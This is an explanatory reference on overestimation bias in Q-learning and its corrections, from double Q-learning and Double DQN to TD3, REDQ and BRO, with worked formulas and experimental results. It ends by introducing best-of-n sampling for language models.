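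They then followed the bias along the best route to a goal, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none before it. The correct Q-values rise along this route because the reward is discounted over fewer steps. But if every update adds the full bias, the Q-values far from the goal approach γc/(1 − γ), which is the accumulation formula again. When this is more than 1, which happens when γ is above 1/(1 + c), places far from the goal appear to be worth more than the goal, and the Q-values fall as the learner gets closer. With five actions and ε = 0.1, this threshold for γ is about 0.94.

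Thrun and Schwartz found a limit of this kind when they trained a simulated robot with five actions to get past an obstacle and reach a goal. The best of the six function approximators they tried learned the task at lower discount factors but failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one of the less successful approximators, Q-values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. They caution that overestimation is only one of the difficulties of combining Q-learning with function approximation, so it may not have caused every failure.

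### When does inflation change behaviour?

Adding 100 to every Q-value would make them all badly wrong but wouldn't change the learner's choices. The learner only compares the actions available in its current state, and, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, uniform inflation leaves those comparisons unchanged. Inflation does harm when it raises the estimated value of a worse action above that of a better one.

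In another calculation, Thrun and Schwartz suppose that the learner has the right Q-values along a 60-step route, except that one update has inflated the value at the start. Discounting makes neighbouring states that far from the goal almost equal in value, so even a slight inflation can reverse their order. To rule out such a reversal with five actions, ε has to be below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal, whatever the discount factor.

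Bootstrapping inflates the values of actions that continue the task but not of actions that end it, whose targets contain no maximum because there is no next state. In the roulette experiment, Q-learning inflated all the bets by almost the same amount, leaving their Q-values within a few cents of each other, while walking away stayed at $0. It therefore got the one comparison that mattered wrong, ranking betting above walking away. In the textbook example, going left picks up the bias from state B, while going right ends the episode and has no bias.

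Exploration can correct some of this bias. A learner that often takes the action with the highest Q-value will keep trying an overrated action, and the results will lower that action's Q-value. Van Hasselt notes that the exploration rule in his grid experiment favoured Q-learning for this reason. The correction is weak when the next state's Q-values are also inflated, because every new target then includes some of that inflation.

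Inflated Q-values do not always lead to worse results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) cites earlier work in which overestimation and underestimation were sometimes harmless, depending on the noise, the gaps between actions, the number of actions and the length of the task. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's blackjack experiment, two versions of Q-learning that slightly overestimated values earned more than two methods that underestimated them. The methods that underestimated tended to refuse another card when they should have taken one.

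Some learning methods also overestimate on purpose. Under a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty, the learner adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, to encourage it to try them. The bonus shrinks as it gains experience. Starting the estimate for every roulette bet at $0 is already slightly optimistic, because every bet loses money on average. Q-learning's inflation, by contrast, appears only after updates and can persist for actions the learner has tried many times. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". After 100,000 trials of each bet, the learner has almost nothing left to discover about roulette, but Q-learning still values another bet at almost $10, even with the better learning rate.

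## How does double Q-learning remove the bias, and what does it cost?

Q-learning uses the same Q-values to pick the best action and to estimate its value, so an overestimate that gets an action picked also inflates its value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with a second, independent set. He calls this method the double estimator.

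### Choosing with one half, valuing with the other

Suppose the inspector reads each machine twice and puts the first readings in half A and the second readings in half B. The inspector picks the machine with the higher reading in half A, tossing a coin if they tie, and reports that machine's reading from half B. If the readings are 11 and 9 in half A and 9 and 11 in half B, the inspector picks the first machine and reports 9. The luck that got the machine picked doesn't affect its second reading, so when both machines make 10 parts an hour, the reported figure averages exactly 10. If the inspector instead averaged each machine's two readings and reported the higher result, the reported figure would be 0.375 too high on average.

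Now suppose one machine makes 11 parts an hour and the other makes 10. Half A points to the worse machine one time in four, when the worse machine reads 11 and the better one reads 10. The reported figure then averages

¾ × 11 + ¼ × 10 = 10.75,

which is 0.25 too low. The higher of the two averages would be only 0.06 too high.

Van Hasselt proves the general result in a short lemma. Let pⱼ be the probability that option j has the highest estimate in half A. The errors in half B are independent of those in half A, so the fact that half A favoured option j carries no information about j's error in half B. On average, j's estimate in half B is its true value, μⱼ. The expected result is therefore

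p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + pₙμₙ.

This is a weighted average of true values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest if half A is certain to pick an option that is best or tied for best. Otherwise, the result is too low on average.

The double estimator thus has an average overstatement of zero. Since overstatement equals maximization bias plus selection loss, its bias is the negative of its selection loss. Wrong choices still cause the full selection loss, and the double estimator makes more of them than the single estimator because it chooses with only half the data.

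The single estimator's bias is largest when all the options have the same true value, but the double estimator is unbiased in that case, because whichever option it selects has the highest true value.

Van Hasselt wrote in 2010 that he knew of no earlier work on the double estimator. In 2013 he analyzed it as a form of cross-validation, the established practice of fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The inspector can also swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results, which leaves the bias unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy.

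### The algorithm

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of Q-values, Qᴬ and Qᴮ. Each step works as follows:

1. In state s, choose an action a using both tables. Van Hasselt averaged the two Q-values for each action and usually took the action with the highest average, with an occasional random action for exploration.
2. Take the action and observe the reward, r, and the next state, s′.
3. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
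4. If it is table A, find a*, the action with the highest Qᴬ-value in s′. Then update Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + α[r + γQᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s, a)].
5. If it is table B, find b*, the action with the highest Qᴮ-value in s′. Then update Qᴮ(s, a) ← Qᴮ(s, a) + α[r + γQᴬ(s′, b*) − Qᴮ(s, a)].
6. Continue from s′.

Step 4 would be ordinary Q-learning if it used Qᴬ(s′, a*) instead of Qᴮ(s′, a*). The random pick in step 3 gives the two tables separate experiences, like the two halves of the inspector's data. But the tables aren't completely separate, because every target for one contains a value from the other. Errors can therefore pass between them, so the lemma describes the algorithm only approximately.

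Van Hasselt proves that both tables converge to the true Q-values with probability one under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, the learner stores its Q-values in a table, and γ is below 1.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and both tables receive infinitely many updates.
- The learning rates for each action add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. Both 1/n and 1/n^0.8 meet this condition.
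- The rewards have finite variance.

To prove that double Q-learning converges, Van Hasselt rewrites the target for table A as Q-learning's usual target plus γ[Qᴮ(s′, a*) − Qᴬ(s′, a*)]. On average, each update moves the difference between the tables towards a value no larger than γ times the largest current difference. Because γ is below 1, the difference shrinks to zero, and the extra term shrinks with it. This leaves ordinary Q-learning, which is known to converge.

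Q-learning has the same guarantee under similar conditions. Any advantage of double Q-learning must therefore come before the Q-values have converged.

### Roulette and the grid

In roulette, double Q-learning approached the true values much more quickly than Q-learning, which still badly overvalued every bet after 100,000 trials. Van Hasselt saw no significant underestimation, but picking the wrong action can't lower the estimates very far in this game, because even a player who never walked away would lose only about $0.05 per spin, or roughly $1 in total after discounting.

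In the three-by-three grid, double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its highest Q-value in the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. Wrong choices lose more reward here than in roulette, because a learner that wandered the grid forever would collect an average of −1 per step, or −20 after discounting. Bootstrapping can pass the losses from wrong choices back from state to state, just as it does overestimates. The rewards still improved because the learner's choices depend only on how it ranks the actions in each state. In preliminary tests on the grid, higher discount factors made Q-learning perform even worse but hardly affected double Q-learning.

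### Why no estimator is unbiased for every set of options

Suppose one option has a true value of 0 and the other a true value of x. The highest true value is 0 while x is negative and equals x once x is positive. Its graph against x is a flat line that turns sharply upwards at x = 0.

With normal noise, any estimator's average result changes smoothly with x, because a small change in x only slightly alters how likely each set of data is. A smooth curve can't follow a sharp corner, so every estimator's average must be wrong for some values of x. The single estimator's average passes above the corner. The double estimator's average passes exactly through the corner but slopes upwards there, so it lies below the true line on both sides. Reproducing the corner would require already knowing which option is better, which is what the data are used to find out.

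Van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof by Blumenthal and Cohen for two normal distributions. Dhariyal and colleagues extended it in 1985 to any number of options and to many other distributions.

### When the correction is worse than the bias

For two options with independent normal noise, the double estimator has a larger bias than the single estimator once the gap between their true values exceeds about 0.75σ, where σ is the standard deviation of an estimate that uses all the data. Van Hasselt found the same reversal in two simulations, one of which tested 30 ads with different click rates. Even leave-one-out cross-validation, which chooses with nearly all the data, had a larger bias than the single estimator.

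In the other simulation, he fitted polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy points and estimated the score of the best degree, where the score was the negative of the prediction error. The highest estimate was 0.018 too high, while holding back one point at a time gave an estimate 0.190 too low, about ten times as far off.

Varma and Simon's classifier test, where the lowest estimated error was 8.3 points below the true 50%, is harder to interpret. Nested cross-validation, which evaluates the chosen setting on data not used to choose it, gave 54.2%. That is 4.2 points too high, a bias about half as large as the original. Varma and Simon attributed the overshoot to training on slightly less data, while Van Hasselt attributes it to selecting settings that are not truly the best. His explanation works only if some settings really are worse than others. If the true error is 50% at every setting,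 as it would be for data with nothing to learn, every setting is equally good, and by his own theorem there should be no bias.

Splitting the data also makes the estimate noisier. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true figure, is a common measure that covers both problems because it equals the squared bias plus the variance. For two equal options with independent normal noise, the single estimator has a mean squared error of σ². The double estimator has one of 2σ², or about 1.3σ² if the halves are swapped and the results averaged, so it is less accurate by this measure even though it has no bias here. With many equal options, the double estimator is more accurate because the single estimator's bias keeps growing as options are added.

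An estimate that is too low on average can still be the better choice. If someone tunes an algorithm and its best score beats a baseline, maximization bias alone may explain the result. Van Hasselt points out that beating the baseline is more convincing when the estimate has no upward bias, although any one estimate can still be too high by chance.

### Getting stuck on a worse policy

Underestimation can also sustain itself. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, built a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.99. In the second state, every action earns 1 and keeps the learner there, so the state is worth 100. In the first state, the learner can stay and earn 1.1 each time, which is worth 110, or earn 1 and move to the second state, which is worth 100. After each exact update, they added uniform noise between -1 and 1 to represent the errors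 of an imperfectly trained function approximator.

A difference of 10 should be easy to see through this noise. But suppose the learner currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and leaving appears to be worth 100. The apparent gap is only 0.26, so the noise makes the learner prefer leaving 38% of the time. The double estimator values this mixture of choices correctly:

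0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16.

The update therefore returns the same value on average, so the learner does not tend to move towards 110. Undervaluing the state makes the two actions look nearly equal, which in turn causes the learner to keep undervaluing the state.

Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point. The example has another at 101.16 and the correct one at 110. Ren and colleagues prove that in their model every fixed point of double Q-learning is the true value of some policy, which may choose partly at random, so none is an overestimate. Clipped double Q-learning, a variant used with neural networks, has several fixed points in a slightly modified example. Whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several is an open question.

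The learner can eventually escape the wrong fixed points. Ren and colleagues compare them to saddle points, where an optimizer can linger before a disturbance moves it on. In a tabular simulation with added normal noise, a series of lucky errors could free the learner, but nearly a third of the runs had still not found the best solution after 200,000 iterations. This doesn't contradict van Hasselt's convergence theorem, which requires learning rates that shrink enough for the noise to average out. The simulation used a constant rate and added fresh noise to every update.

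### Slower learning

Each table receives only about half the updates. Van Hasselt argued that double Q-learning still uses its data as well as Q-learning does, because the learner consults both tables when it acts. Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, found that it learns more slowly at first than Q-learning at the same learning rate. Doubling its rate removes this disadvantage. They proved that with learning rates of g/n for Q-learning and 2g/n for double Q-learning, where g is a large enough constant, each table's long-run mean squared error is at least as large as Q-learning's, and the error of the two tables' average equals Q-learning's.

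The disagreement with van Hasselt is smaller than it looks. In his experiments, each table's learning rate depended on its own number of updates. After n tries of an action, each table had received about n/2 updates, so his linear rate was already about 2/n.

The proof assumes that both algorithms converge and that there is only one optimal policy. Late in learning, the maximum in the update therefore always selects the same action in each state, and maximization bias has disappeared. The equal errors don't show that double Q-learning is useless earlier on. Assuming a single optimal policy also excludes exact ties, where the single estimator's bias is largest.

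Weng and colleagues also measured how quickly each method learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Q-learning needed an average of 645 episodes to reach a good policy. Double Q-learning with twice the learning rate needed 518, or 488 when the researchers averaged its two tables. At the same learning rate as Q-learning, double Q-learning did much worse than the other methods. In a variant of the textbook example where going left is slightly worse, Q-learning often went left in the early episodes, while double Q-learning did not.

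### Estimators in between

Because the single estimator is too high and the double estimator too low, an obvious compromise is to mix them. Zhang, Pan and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Weighted Double Q-Learning*, do this with the aim of balancing the two biases. In an update of table A, the value of the next state takes the form

wQᴬ(s′, a*) + (1 − w)Qᴮ(s′, a*),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the single estimator and a weight of 0 gives the double estimator.

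*Self-correcting Q-learning* gets a similar effect from one set of Q-values at two different times. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, first calculate an adjusted score for each action in the next state:

Qᵝ(s′, a) = Qₙ(s′, a) − β[Qₙ(s′, a) − Qₙ₋₁(s′, a)].

The learner picks the action with the highest adjusted score but values it with the unadjusted Qₙ. The adjustment lowers the score of an action whose Q-value has just risen, since the rise may be luck. At β = 1, the learner picks the action using the previous Q-values. A larger β penalizes a recent rise more.

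Zhu and Rigotti prove that, for suitably independent estimates, the bias lies between those of the single and double estimators. In that setting, the result is a weighted mixture with w = 1/β. For two options with normal noise, β = 2 removes the bias when the gap is about 0.6θ, and β = 4 when it is about 0.24θ, with θ now measured on the estimates used for choosing. Nearly equal options therefore need a larger β, and no finite β is enough when they are exactly equal. Successive Q-values in a real learner are related in a more complicated way, so the proof is only a guide. Zhu and Rigotti recommend a β of 2 to 4, or more when rewards are very noisy. They also prove that the algorithm converges to the true Q-values when the learner uses a table.

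The *two-sample-test estimator* of Waltz and Okhrin averages all the options that the data can't clearly separate from the leader. For each option i, it calculates

Tᵢ = (Xᵢ − X_max)/√(σᵢ² + σ_max²),

where X_max is the highest estimate and σᵢ and σ_max are the estimated noise in the two options' estimates. It drops every option whose Tᵢ is below z_α, the point that a standard normal draw falls below with probability α, and averages the estimates that remain. At α = 0.5, only the highest estimate survives, so the result is the single estimator. Lowering α keeps more options and pulls the result down. At α = 0.10, two options with equal noise are averaged if their estimates lie within 1.8σ of each other.

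The bias formulas for two options with independent normal noise give the following results, in units of σ. All four methods use the same total amount of data.

| Gap, δ | Single estimator | Double estimator | Mixture, w = ½ | Two-sample test, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.20 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
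| 3 | +0.01 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The double estimator has the smallest bias when the options are equal, and the single estimator has the smallest bias when the gap is 2σ or more. In between, the two-sample test does best at a gap of 0.5σ and the even mixture at 1σ. Other settings of w and α would change the gaps at which each estimator does best.

Ranking the estimators by mean squared error gives a different order when the two options are equally good. Waltz and Okhrin compared their estimator with the single and double estimators in the same two-option problem, using significance levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. At all three levels, theirs had the lowest error when the options were equal, because averaging two equally good options reduces the noise without any selection loss. When the gap was large, the single estimator was best. If the options'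 errors are positively correlated, the formula for Tᵢ overstates the noise in their difference, so the test keeps options it should drop and the resulting estimate is too low. Subtracting the estimated covariance corrects this.

*Maxmin Q-learning* takes a different approach. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N tables and use the lowest of the N Q-values for each action before taking the maximum over actions. The target is

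r + γ max_a′ min_i Qⁱ(s′, a′).

For n equally good actions with independent uniform errors between −ε and ε, they show that the bias in the target is γε(1 − 2t), where

t = n! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (n + 1/N)].

With one table, this is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. For ten actions, and leaving out the factor γ, the bias is 0.82ε with one table, 0.46ε with two, 0.19ε with three and very close to zero with four. With five or more, it is negative. But the tables must share a fixed amount of data, so each extra table also increases ε.

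The formula applies only to equal actions. If one action is far better than the rest, the maximum always selects it, and the lowest of its N estimates is too low by ε(N − 1)/(N + 1) on average, or 0.6ε with four tables. As the gap widens, the double estimator's bias disappears, but the maxmin bias grows more negative until it reaches this limit. Maxmin therefore suits states with many near-equal actions better than states with one clearly best action.

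Lan and colleagues also tested how the direction of the bias affects learning. They changed the textbook example so that going left leads to eight equally good actions with noisy rewards. When those rewards were negative on average, going left was a mistake, and double Q-learning found the right policy fastest. When they were positive on average, Q-learning was fastest, maxmin Q-learning made progress with every number of tables tested, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

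The lemma alone doesn't explain that failure, because the double estimator has no bias when the options have equal true values. But the lemma assumes unbiased estimates, and a learner that chooses its own actions may not have them. An action that starts with unlucky rewards looks bad, so the learner tries it less often and is slow to correct its low Q-value.

The best w, β, α or N depends on the true gaps, which the learner doesn't know. To estimate the highest true value from a fixed set of data, van Hasselt suggests calculating both the highest estimate and one or more cross-validation estimates. If they are close together, they are more likely to be accurate. If they are far apart, the true value will often lie between them, but he advises against just taking the midpoint, because in some problems nearly all the error is on one side.

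## Do the corrections still work with neural networks?

In the roulette and grid experiments, the noise came from random rewards. When a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, its approximation errors also act as noise, even if nothing in the game is random.

### Noise without chance

Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with an example that has no randomness. The state s is a number between −6 and 6, and in every state all ten actions have the same true value, which is sin(s) in one version and 2e^(−s²) in two others. For each action, the researchers fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a set of whole-number states. Each action's set left out two neighbouring states (−5 and −4 for the first action, −4 and −3 for the second, and so on). The ten curves therefore differ, although all the data are exact and come from the same function.

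At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value. Making the curves more flexible made the overestimates larger. Polynomials of degree 6 were too stiff to pass through all their points, while those of degree 9 could fit the points but strayed further from the truth between them. Picking the action with one set of curves and valuing it with curves fitted to different states gave results much closer to the true value on average.

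### DQN and Double DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) is a form of Q-learning that Mnih and colleagues used in 2015 to play Atari 2600 games from screen images. Its network takes the last four frames as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it.

Training a network to change one Q-value also changes others, including those that the targets depend on. To keep the targets steady, DQN calculates them with a second network, the target network. This is a copy of the main network that stays fixed for 10,000 steps, until a fresh copy replaces it. If θ stands for the main network's weights and θ⁻ for the copy's, DQN's target is

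r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).

The copy both picks the best action and values it, so DQN is a single estimator. Double DQN changes only how the action is picked. Its target is

r + γQ(s′, a*; θ⁻),

where a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the main network, Q(s′, a′; θ). The copy still supplies the value. This change needs no additional network, but it separates the two roles only partly, because the copy is an earlier version of the main network and shares many of its errors. Just after each refresh, the two are identical and Double DQN is the same as ordinary Q-learning.

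A short calculation shows how much bias remains when the errors are partly shared. Suppose n actions have the same true value, the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and independent between actions, and each action's errors in the two networks have correlation ρ. If the first network overrates an action by x, the second overrates it by ρx on average. The bias is therefore

ρσκₙ.

For ten actions of equal value, the bias is 1.54σ when the networks are identical and 1.39σ when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.9. It is zero only when the errors are uncorrelated.

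In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on deterministic Atari games with a flexible network, conditions they considered favourable for Q-learning. DQN still overestimated values in all 49 games. They scaled each game's scores so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. With settings chosen for DQN, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%.

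According to the published scores, Double DQN did better than DQN in 30 games and worse in 18, and both scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped just as its value estimates began to rise sharply, which suggests that the overestimation was hurting its play. In Pong, however, DQN played optimally despite overestimating slightly.

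The researchers also tested a tuned version of Double DQN that refreshed the copy a third as often, so the two networks were identical less often. In games that began from positions reached by a human expert, the tuned version raised the median from 88.4% to 116.7%. It also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so the longer interval accounts for only part of this gain.

### Deep Double Q-learning

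Double DQN borrows one idea from double Q-learning but trains only one set of Q-values. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, returned to the original design and trained two. When they update the first, the target is

r + γQ(s′, a*; θ₂⁻),

where a* is now the action with the highest value in the first function's own target copy, Q(s′, a′; θ₁⁻). To update the second, they swap the roles. In the main version, the two value functions share every hidden layer of one network and differ only in the final output layer. Each trains on its own random sample from a shared replay buffer.

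Nagarajan and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. At each step, the simulator had a 25% chance of ignoring the chosen action and repeating the previous one, so the games were no longer deterministic. The researchers measured overestimation as the discounted reward that the Q-values predicted minus the discounted reward that the learner collected. This measure compares the estimates with the value of the learner's own policy, not the best possible policy, so it is closer to what this reference calls overstatement than to maximization bias. It also includes any inflation that bootstrapping has passed back from later states.

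Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the learners earned no rewards. Deep Double Q-learning also overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. It performed better than Double DQN in 47 games, and its interquartile mean score was 31% higher. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the normalized scores across all games and runs, so a few extreme results can't dominate it.

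Two other versions gave the value functions more independence:

| What the two value functions share | Typical error in the value estimates | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Too high, but less so than in Double DQN | +31% |
| Only the layers that process the image | Lower than with all layers shared, and often too low | +32% |
| No layers | Lowest of the three, and often too low | +23% |

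The more layers the functions shared, the higher their estimates were. This fits the formula above, since shared layers tend to produce shared errors. The formula doesn't explain why some estimates were too low, because it assumes all the actions are equally good. One possible reason is that the learner acted on the average of the two value functions, while each target used the value of an action chosen with only one of them. The average should lead to better choices than either function alone.

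In van Hasselt's original algorithm, each experience also updates only one of the tables. To reproduce this, Nagarajan and colleagues split the replay buffer in two on a subset of 11 games, giving each value function its own data. Overestimation fell further, as they expected, but the score also fell, slightly when the value functions shared layers and substantially when they used fully separate networks.

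Splitting the data hurts a neural network more than a table, because the network must also learn which features of the screen matter. If the two functions share layers, both halves of the data still train those layers. Separate networks keep the estimates independent, which removes the bias, but each network has to learn everything from half the data.

Deep Double Q-learning also makes half as many training updates as Double DQN, which might by itself have slowed the build-up of inflated values. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of updates. Scores fell, but overestimation remained lower than with Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's updates didn't improve its scores. Training a second value function therefore seems to matter in its own right. The slowdown was modest, at 11% relative to Double DQN for the main version and 25% for the version with separate networks.

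### Taking the lower of two estimates

An Atari game offers at most 18 actions, so a program can compare all their Q-values. That isn't possible for a robot that can apply any amount of force at each joint, because it has infinitely many actions. Actor-critic methods handle this with two kinds of network. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor proposes an action in each state. Training adjusts the actor to propose actions with higher estimated Q-values.

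The program never calculates a maximum over all actions, but training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher critic estimates, so it can settle on an action whose estimate is too high. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this produces overestimates under fairly mild assumptions, and they observed clear overestimation in simulated walking and hopping tasks.

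Double DQN's change made little difference in actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the current networks and their older copies are too similar to provide independent estimates. Applying double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics trained on the same replay buffer and each supplied the other's targets.

Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates:

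r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a*), Q₂(s′, a*)).

Here an actor trained on the first critic produces the action a*, and both Q-values come from target networks. Both critics train towards this target. The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often than the critics. It adds a little random noise to a* so that the target doesn't depend on a narrow peak in a critic's estimates.

The size of the remaining bias is easy to work out for n equally good actions with independent normal errors. Suppose the first critic picks the action it rates highest. On average, its own estimate of that action is too high by σκₙ, while the second critic's estimate is right. The lower of two numbers equals their sum minus the higher one. In this case, the higher one is the largest of n + 1 independent errors: n from the first critic and one from the second. The bias is therefore

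σκₙ + 0 − σκₙ₊₁ = −σ(κₙ₊₁ − κₙ).

With independent critics, the clipped estimate is always too low on average. Its bias is −0.28σ for two equal actions and −0.05σ for ten. The bias is largest, at −0.56σ, when one action is so much better that noise never affects the choice, which is equivalent to n = 1. If the two critics had identical errors, taking the lower estimate would change nothing and the bias would still be +σκₙ. Real critics fall somewhere in between because they share their training data and targets.

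Clipping also lowers noisy estimates more than precise ones. This counteracts the maximum's tendency to favour badly measured options, and Fujimoto and colleagues expected it to make training safer and more stable.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tests how much clipping contributes to TD3 by removing it and, separately, by replacing it with each of the older corrections. The table gives average rewards over ten runs on four simulated bodies.

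| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with clipping | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's change instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing clipping cut the reward for Ant, a four-legged body, by 80%. HalfCheetah's reward was slightly higher without clipping, and highest with Double DQN's change, even though that change had done little to reduce overestimation.

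Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimates are far less harmful than overestimates, because the actor avoids underestimated actions and so doesn't pass their low values on to other states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear valuable, while underestimation may only slow its progress.

But avoiding an action also leaves its low estimate uncorrected. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes this problem as pessimistic underexploration. Too much pessimism can also put the actions in the wrong order, as *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose one action is worth 10 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 3, while another is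 worth 9 with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each gives 7 and 8, so the worse action looks better.

### Larger ensembles

In maxmin Q-learning, adding value functions also makes the estimates more pessimistic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ), separated the number of value functions from the amount of pessimism. REDQ trains ten value functions, or critics. For each update, it picks two at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for all ten. The actor trains on the average of all ten.

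They analysed a tabular version with N critics, where each target uses the lowest of M estimates. If the critics' errors are independent, average zero and follow the same distribution, the bias added by an update depends on M but not on N. This bias is never negative when M = 1, and raising M lowers it. Adding critics without changing M makes their average less noisy but leaves this bias the same. For a clearly best action with normal errors, the lowest of two estimates is 0.56σ too low on average, while the lowest of ten would be 1.54σ too low.

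Chen and colleagues designed REDQ to learn from less experience by making 20 training updates for every step in the environment. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, usually makes one. When they ran SAC with 20, its bias on Ant fluctuated during training and varied greatly between states and actions. Averaging all the critics without taking a minimum worked better than SAC with 20 updates, but REDQ learned much faster than either. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low, by a nearly constant amount.

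A constant error doesn't affect which action looks best, so the researchers argue that the evenness of the bias matters as much as its average size. In their tests, setting M too large made the estimates so low that learning was difficult. Taking the lowest estimate from the whole ensemble, as in maxmin Q-learning, led to instability and poor results with more than three critics.

### Does less overestimation mean a better policy?

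Clipping was standard in actor-critic methods by the time Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested whether it was still needed alongside general methods for stabilizing neural networks, in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024). One of these methods, layer normalization, rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard range. Another periodically resets the network's weights and retrains it on the stored data. The researchers tried 64 combinations of techniques in SAC on 14 simulated tasks, with ten runs for each combination.

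Overestimation and low rewards tended to occur together, which seems to support reducing overestimation. But layer normalization reduced it more than clipping or two methods that adjust pessimism during training did. Once the network had general stabilizers, adding a technique aimed specifically at overestimation often lowered rewards.

The results also depended on the task. Clipping helped in the locomotion tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies learn to move, but it hurt performance considerably in MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. One of the adjustable methods, which sets its pessimism according to the rewards earned, did well in the Control Suite. Layer normalization was essential for teaching a simulated dog to trot and run, but it performed very poorly in MetaWorld.

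In the dog tasks, where overestimation was highest, the size of the critic's gradients, a sign of unstable training, predicted reward better than overestimation did. Some of the link between overestimation and poor performance may therefore exist because unstable training causes both.

A second study, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), dropped clipping altogether. Its algorithm, BRO, computes targets from the average of two critics' estimates instead of the lower one. BRO uses a critic with about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. It also uses layer normalization, resets and weight decay, which discourages large weights. BRO outperformed the leading methods of the time across 40 simulated control tasks.

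When the researchers put clipping back, performance fell sharply. Only shrinking the critic and reducing the number of training updates had comparable effects. They also reported no overestimation without clipping, provided that the network was well regularized. They showed why this condition matters by running BRO on the dog tasks with three different network designs:

| Network design | Average Q-value | Final reward |
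|---|---|---|
| BRO's own design | 58 | 764 |
| An earlier design with another form of normalization | 154 | 74 |
| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |

Without normalization, the Q-values exploded. The earlier design had far lower Q-values than the plain network but still earned less reward, so keeping the estimates under control was not enough to produce a good policy.

These results weaken the case for always taking the lower estimate, but they don't show that an average is always better. The two studies share several researchers, and both started from SAC and used simulated bodies whose positions and movements the learner could read directly rather than from images. In the BRO experiments, Nauman and colleagues found that the benefits of optimism, including those of removing clipping, were largest early in training and with smaller critics, so the choice between the average and the minimum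 may matter less as critics grow.

Correcting underestimation doesn't guarantee better results either. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) studied actors much smaller than usual. Several ways of regularizing the critic made its estimates less pessimistic but did little to improve performance.

The need for pessimism also depends on whether the learner can test its estimates. An online learner can correct some of its overestimates by exploring. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning, the danger for such a learner is that inflated values can make its network's weights grow until the network loses its ability to learn. Normalization and resets may prevent this without pessimism. An offline learner has only a fixed set of past data. If it overrates an action that the data barely cover, it can't try the action and correct the mistake,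 so it often still needs pessimism.

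## What does best-of-n sampling select when the answers are about equally good?

Best-of-n sampling applies the inspector's choice to a language model's answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw n answers to the same question independently from a language model. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
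2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

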